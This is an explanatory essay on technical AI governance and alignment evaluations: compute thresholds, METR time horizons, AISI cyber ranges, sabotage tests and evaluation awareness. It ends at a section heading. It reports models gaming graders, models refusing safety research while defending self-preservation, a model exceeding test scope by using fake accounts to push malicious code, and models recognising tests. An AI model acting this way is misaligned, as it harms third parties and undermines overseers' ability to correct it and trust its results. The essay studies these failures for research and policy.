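# Technical AI governance as research for both policy and alignment

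## What technical AI governance and alignment research are

Technical AI governance is scientific and engineering work that helps people govern artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers test AI models, measure the computing power used to build them, look for ways to check that companies and states keep their agreements, and design controls for the chips that AI runs on. Researchers in the neighbouring field of alignment, who use some of the same tools, try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

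The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which takes technical work. Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office sent companies its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects.

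A company that wants to comply has to decide how thorough its test must be. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how developers should meet its requirements. The European Commission issued a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), to fill the gap ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Companies that sign it agree to use qualified testers, who must work at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a malicious user would. Testers must also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks. The Code is less definite about computing power, calling for "adequate compute budgets" and "sufficiently long" test runs.

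The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a model's results depend on how long the test runs. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI researchers gave models hacking tasks and varied the number of tokens (fragments of words) that each model could use before the test stopped. They then estimated the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models, the estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the models. But AISI has also pointed out that beyond some point, extra tokens cost money and reveal nothing new. It is still working to define "minimum informative budgets".

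Token budgets are only one of the choices involved. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the rate at which a model produces harmful output depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to provoke the harm, how they score the answers, what attacker they have in mind and how they sample. Lawmakers who require a test without specifying these choices leave the measurement undefined, and they need technical help to define it.

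### Models, weights and chips

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. They start with weights that are close to random and feed in examples, most often text. The model predicts the next token, and a training program measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can write, answer questions and produce code. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding the answers and actions they prefer.

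Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. The chips combine the user's text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The finished weights are a large file. Anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's consent and train it further to remove its safeguards.

An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. Developers of large models connect thousands of AI chips together in data centres.

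"Compute" means the computing power, or the number of operations, used to train or run a model. The unit for training is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The AI Act presumes that a model has the abilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the gap between AI rules and the tools for carrying them out, discusses this provision. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips in perfect step would need less than 12 days, though real ones would take somewhat longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A training run of this size takes expensive equipment and a good deal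 of electricity, so governments can look for physical signs of it.

### The two fields

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Much of the research on it belongs to law, economics, political science and philosophy. Technical AI governance is the part that uses engineering, mathematics, computer science and the physical sciences to produce analysis and tools that support AI governance. For example, if a rule forbids training a model above a certain size without a licence, technical research is needed to find out whether an inspector could catch a violator. The paper compares the field to the technology that regulators use to supervise finance and that banks use to comply with financial rules.

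Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, and the word also refers to research on how to achieve this. The problem arises because developers can reward behaviour they can observe and score, but cannot write a goal directly into the model's weights. If they reward answers that human raters approve of, the model may learn to give correct answers or ones that only sound correct, and its scores can look the same in both cases. Even a very capable model may pursue something its developers never wanted.

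The programme of a recent meeting gives an idea of what alignment researchers work on. The organisers of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) list five core topics:

- model evaluations;
- interpretability, which is the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers what it is computing;
- robustness, or whether a model keeps behaving well when it meets unusual or hostile inputs;
- scalable oversight, meaning methods by which people can supervise AI on work too long or too difficult for them to check unaided;
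- AI governance.

Reuel and colleagues say technical work contributes to governance in three ways: identifying where action is needed, informing decisions, and enhancing the options. For example, researchers who follow progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk of convincing fakes, and so identify a need for rules before the fakes are widespread. Better models of how an AI system might cause harm would inform a government's choice of policy, because officials could target the step where the harm arises. Reliable tests that require only sending a model questions and reading its answers could allow more outside auditors to check more systems. That would enhance a regulator's options, since safety requirements are more useful when someone can enforce them.

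Policymakers have sometimes acted before they had the technical advice they needed. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gave the example of watermarking, which hides a machine-readable mark in AI output so that others can recognise it later. Watermarking was very popular in policy circles a few years ago, although it was uncertain, and to some extent still was when he spoke, whether anyone could build a mark that survives a determined attempt to remove it. A user can remove a mark from text by rewording it. Bucknall also stressed that information has to travel in both directions between technical experts and policymakers. Experts may propose several ways of counting the compute behind a model. Policymakers then look at which models each method would cover, may decide that they want to cover only a handful, and ask the experts to adjust the proposal.

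### From a blog post to a conference workshop

The field is young. In *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), Mauricio Baker addressed people who thought they had to choose between technical work on alignment and non-technical work on governance. He described another option, technical work that affects the course of AI mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed, rather than by making progress on technical safety problems. Baker cited one expert's estimate that the equivalent of about 8 to 15 full-time people were then doing such work with a focus on especially large-scale risks.

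Most of Baker's examples concerned enforcement, and he called his hardware examples speculative. Devices on a data centre's network switches might detect very large training runs, and counters on chips might let an agency monitor how much compute a company was using. He took the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, though he admitted it was a limited one. Its inspectors use a wide range of equipment to check that countries comply with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Baker wrote little about model evaluations in the original post, but in a later update he listed them among the categories he had under-emphasised or missed.

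Two papers from 2024 set out a research agenda for the field. In their June position paper, Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical state of the art. They found that several jurisdictions required tests of what models can do, though it was unclear how to do this comprehensively and reliably. They also wrote that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. The July survey by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, which has 33 authors including Baker, sorts the field's open problems into a grid.

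More than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers then met in Washington at the end of May and start of June 2025, according to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025). The field had grown since Baker's estimate, but the two figures can't show by how much, because Baker estimated full-time work and this one counts attendees. On 19 July 2025, Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) held the first *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research. According to the think tank interface, the workshop responded to a problem in which regulators and AI companies often lacked the technical tools to implement existing policies.

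ICML scheduled the second workshop for 10 July 2026 in Seoul. Its organisers, Soder and Wei, listed evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples of the field's work in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, and said the field still lacked a consistent, dedicated venue. Six of the papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for its theoretical work on alignment, which now has a technical governance team. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes one paper on software that infers from a chip's power and memory use whether it is training a model. Another, which won the workshop's best-paper award, shows that an auditor who knows the details of a developer's set-up can reproduce a model's outputs exactly. Baker could offer little of this kind in 2022, but researchers have since begun to build and test some of the methods that enforcement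 would need.

### Four tools and an open question

Much of this work concerns four kinds of tool.

Evaluations are tests of a model. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, and an alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do when testers leave the choice of behavior open.

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations went into training a model. Lawmakers use these estimates to set compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply.

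Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept. For instance, a company might claim that its data centre has only run finished models and has trained no new ones. Here the company is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. Verification is difficult largely because the prover wants to keep its code, data and weights secret.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or its built-in software that report or limit how someone uses the chip. A chip might count its operations, or stop working when its owner's authorisation expires.

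It is unclear how much of this belongs to governance alone. Reuel and colleagues separate technical AI governance from safety and alignment research because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly, although in a footnote they include safety measures that support governance. But Soder and Wei list evaluations first among their examples of technical AI governance, and the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists them first among its core topics. A test that detects a model deceiving its testers may give a regulator grounds to act, and it gives an alignment researcher a fault to study. People in both fields disagree about which of the four tools serve both groups in this way, how well they serve each, and whether either kind of research could do without the other.

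## How tests of a model's abilities lead to decisions

A capability evaluation starts from a harm that someone fears, such as an AI system breaking into company networks without human help. Testers can't let a model attack real companies, so they build tasks that stand in for the harm and score the model on them. They try to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, by giving it suitable software tools, a generous token budget and several attempts. They may also ask the developer to switch off the model's trained refusals.

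A test score requires action only if someone has set a threshold and said what must happen when a model reaches it, such as adding safeguards before release. The threshold should come first, because a developer who already knows the score can set the threshold just above it.

### Thresholds in a company policy and in EU law

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. OpenAI says a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems (those set up to resist attack) and turn them into working attacks with no human involved. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither description contains a number, so OpenAI's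 staff have to judge whether test results meet either description.

OpenAI applied the policy to its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026, before release. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra include monitoring all of the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The company also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

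OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the company's safety report as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

OpenAI judges itself at every step here. The EU AI Act leaves less to the company, because a model's training compute usually determines whether it must be evaluated. The developer must include adversarial attacks in its tests and reduce the risks it finds. But the Act doesn't specify a score at which a model becomes too dangerous, and EU law largely lets developers set the risk thresholds it requires them to have. Companies that sign the Code of Practice define their own risk tiers in measurable terms, decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead,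 and report to the AI Office.

### Time horizons

Most test scores mean little to the people who have to act on them. A minister who hears that a model solved 60% of a set of programming tasks doesn't know whether to worry. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests how well AI models work on their own, reports its results in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

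METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which begins by timing people on a suite of tasks. The suite has 228 tasks in software engineering and related fields, typically with about four human attempts at each (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

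Next, METR tunes the set-up on a small separate group of tasks. Staff choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main group and check the runs for cheating and for token budgets that were too small. These steps take at least one to two weeks.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

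log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

METR estimates α for each model, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, for which the left side is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every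 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026. That was the last point on METR's original plot, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

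The best models' abilities are hard to measure because there are too few tasks that these models fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Harder tasks are expensive to make. For example, timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take a full working week would require 4,800 hours of skilled labour.

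The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than eight months of progress at one doubling every seven months. If a statute set a threshold at "a horizon of 16 hours", nobody could determine to within a year when models would reach it.

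### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what people want it to measure, such as the ability to develop software or, more ambitiously, to do AI research. A test can be precise and still lack construct validity.

Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist for time horizons. They ask whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number each for difficulty and ability is enough, and whether human time means the same thing from task to task. They also ask whether human time predicts what AI systems find hard, and whether it does so evenly along the scale. Their own analysis covers only the last two questions. On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one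 that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on METR's plot.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure on the first question. Software marks the answers automatically, which rules out most tasks that need judgement. No task involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

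METR concedes much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project, and reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents at the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates on real work are far lower than an older model's 16-hour horizon alone would suggest, though the models and the tasks both differ. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

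METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models were still weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

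Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. Time horizons predict success on software tasks, their trend holds up under reanalysis, and some feared harms would mostly involve such tasks. The objection is much stronger when someone uses a time horizon to forecast the automation of research, or of office work in general.

### A simulated company network

Evaluators can also improve construct validity by making the task resemble the harm. For its hacking tests, the UK's AISI once relied on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model looks for a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and that they hardly represent a defender who is watching. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a realistic layout and defensive software.

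In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range that simulated the network of a small, weakly defended company. It then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It represents the network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the April range, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance.

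AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that of GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

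AISI listed many limits of the test. It ran the models without their safeguards. Automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no security team was there to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it clashed with the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range also had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on. The most awkward limit was a set-up mistake that let the models reach internal systems AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The models still had no login details, but they no longer had to get in from outside, which was part of the intended problem.

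On balance, this result supports the Critical rating that OpenAI had given both models. The evidence mainly concerns the second of OpenAI's two descriptions of that rating, a new attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The network was hardened, the models received only an objective, and AISI observed them doing original security research to reach it. The head start weakens the evidence for the "start to finish" part, and a single simulated network can't show what would happen across many real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range distinguished Critical models from one that OpenAI had rated High.

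### What a failed task leaves open

If neither Astra model had solved the range, AISI could not have concluded that they were unable to. A result depends partly on the set-up, as AISI's experiment with token budgets showed, and testers try only a few set-ups and report the best score. A success shows that a model can do a task, but after a failure, a different set-up might still succeed. Evaluators therefore call the measured score a lower bound on the model's real ability, which is the best score anyone could get from it with any set-up.

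AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrower hacking tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so under that limit AISI would have stopped it about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure. AISI calls even the actual result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it.

An earlier outside test of GPT-6 Astra was more reassuring. In September 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Less than three months later, AISI watched the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because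 Irregular's targets may have been tougher and the model did not have the accidental head start it had in AISI's test. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to treat Irregular's finding as proof that hardened networks were safe.

A model might also fail on purpose, for example because it recognises that it is being tested. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which can make scores too high because a model that games the marking software gets credit for work it hasn't done. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability only after someone has removed the false successes.

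Unrealistic tasks can make a model look more capable than it would be in real life, while weak elicitation makes it look less capable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and readers cannot tell from a single score which is larger.

### Acting without proof

If a model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks an ability, tests can never show that the model is safe. Critics can fairly add that policies based on thresholds encourage people to forget this. A company that reports a model as "below the threshold" appears to have shown that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but its tests may have missed it.

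One reply is that most precautions don't require proof of danger. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. The precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, and a test result can raise p enough to meet this condition while leaving it far below 1. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement follows this logic, since the company treated doubt about the Critical level as a reason to act.

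The NCSC reasoned in the same way about Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, so he expected comparable abilities to be freely available during 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards to hinder attackers. He advised organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, as Help Net Security reports. AISI supplied the measurement, and the NCSC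 interpreted it and gave advice. The test triggered no threshold or legal duty, so each organisation decides for itself what to do.

This reply justifies adding safeguards after a high or uncertain score, but not dropping them after a low one. It also becomes less useful as models improve. Once the best models solve every test that evaluators can build, "cannot rule out" applies to each new release and no longer distinguishes between them. A developer then has to show that its safeguards work against a model it assumes to be dangerous.

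Anthropic has acted on what it expects of future models. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 5 November 2026 METR, whose researchers had worked inside the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed. Five days after METR's estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 filing (the document a company submits before it sells shares to the public in the United States) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had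 observed in current models.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra concerned a finished model, which AISI could run 12 times on a range. An expectation can't be tested that way, and outsiders have little to check it against because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

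Still, there is a good case for basing thresholds on expected abilities. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits for a clear measurement may get it too late. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. AISI expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her prediction already felt much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). A company that acts on expectations will sometimes take precautions it did not need, and it should publish enough of its reasoning for others to judge how often.

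### Uses for alignment research

Evaluators run capability tests mainly to inform decisions about release and security, but the tests also help alignment researchers estimate, among other things, how much a failure of alignment would matter. A model that would try to escape its developers' control is less dangerous if it lacks the skill to succeed. METR is trying to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to loss of control, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The lower-bound problem applies here too, so a developer can cite a model's weakness as evidence of safety only while the model fails easy tests by a wide margin. Models no longer fail easy hacking tests by such a margin.

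The records of the test runs are also useful to alignment researchers. METR's reviewers looked for cheating in GPT-5 to keep their scores accurate, but each case they found is also an example of a model pursuing a high score instead of the task its developers intended, which is the fault that alignment researchers study. While comparing two cyber ranges, AISI likewise found agents behaving in ways it had not authorised.

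Some alignment researchers hope to hand part of their work to AI. METR's November results directly measure how well models can design evaluations, which is a core part of alignment research. None of the models produced a design that METR's staff could use.

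## How tests of a model's alignment serve researchers and regulators

Once evaluators can no longer rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, they need to know whether it would use that ability unprompted. O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that this now matters as much as the ability. Alignment evaluations, which leave the model free to misbehave, give regulators and alignment researchers some evidence of whether it would.

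### A test for sabotage

AI companies plan to have AI models do much of their research, including safety research on later models. A model with its own goals could secretly do that work badly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for this: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

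The researchers told each model that it was a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and gave it a task that involved improving, changing or monitoring an AI model. They varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or better at mathematics;
- the method, such as writing training data or summarising experiments;
- whether the model under study was the tested model itself;
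- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

Every scenario left room for deliberately poor work, which would usually keep the model under study closer to the tested model's own values.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, wrote the user's messages and made up the output of the software tools. It used Petri, an open-source testing program that AISI had extended to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If the tested model refused or wrote that it might be in a test, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

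A language model then graded the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and flagged a small share of them. AISI staff read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They did not confirm any sabotage by the four models.

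A reasonable justification is not conclusive, though. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The grader seemed to be wrong based on what the model had written, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. Souly and colleagues likewise say they can't completely rule out that some of the behaviour flagged in their tests was attempted sabotage, though their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the task.

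AISI did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The purpose of the research affected the refusal rate most. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 sometimes argued that a model's wish to preserve itself was legitimate in certain circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it right. They also objected to taking part in their own training without proper human approval. But overall they refused about as often when the research concerned another model as when it concerned them. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also declined an AISI staff member's request to format text describing the scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception.

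The main result for a government is that no sabotage was confirmed, which is some evidence that these models would not corrupt safety research if a company relied on them to do it. Alignment researchers have more to learn from the refusals. A model that declines openly is much safer than one that agrees and does the work badly, because its developer knows to find another way to do the work. Still, it is a problem for a developer if its model won't help correct a trait in its successors, and the developer's own training may have caused that problem.

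### What a clean result supports

Suppose a model commits sabotage in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no sabotage in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

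p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the true rate of sabotage could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would complete 300 runs without sabotage about one time in 20. At that rate, a company that gave the model a million similar tasks could expect 10,000 acts of sabotage. To lower this upper bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

The number of useful runs is usually smaller than the total. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, and a grader may miss some of the sabotage that does occur. If a share r of runs end in refusal and the grader catches a share s of sabotage, the bound becomes about 3/(n(1 − r)s). If both shares are one half, 300 runs with no detected sabotage give a bound of 4%. Runs may also not be independent. If a model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, running 30 scenarios ten times each gives no more information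 than running each once, and the bound rises to almost 10%.

It takes far fewer runs to show that a model misbehaves. In another of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. AISI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, but AISI and Anthropic later searched the transcripts for evidence about the model's alignment and published their findings.

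These calculations all concern how often a model acts badly in tests. They apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model that can recognise a test might behave differently.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Researchers measure it in three main ways, which can give very different figures for the same model.

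The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions the possibility in its answers or written reasoning. In the sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI could not see its full reasoning. Such counts are a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien cites AISI's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which identified tests correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Between the two models, the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test fell from 11% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was going away.

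Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. But questions that work well with one model can do little better than chance with another, and 11% of the variation in the answers came from which model had written the transcript.

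AISI questioned the models directly to find out how they recognise a test. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell AISI's simulation from records of its staff's real work, and the best model was right 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, and their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. More convincing software wouldn't remove that clue. Souly and colleagues argue that the clue may do less harm than it seems to, because a model doing equally sensitive real work would have the same suspicions, so its behaviour in the test would still represent its behaviour in that work.

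The third way is to look inside the model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to check transcripts of its automated alignment tests for internal signs that the model took the situation for a test. In 43% of transcripts, the tools linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. AISI tested a pre-release version of the same model and found that it considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The two figures are compatible because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

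Test recognition could greatly weaken the 3/n bound. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and seldom suspects a test in real use. Only 12 of 300 clean runs would then carry any information about how it behaves in real use. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 22%, compared with 1% for 300 informative runs. If the model recognised every test, there would be no bound. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a clean score alone could not rule it out.

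### Which way awareness pushes the results

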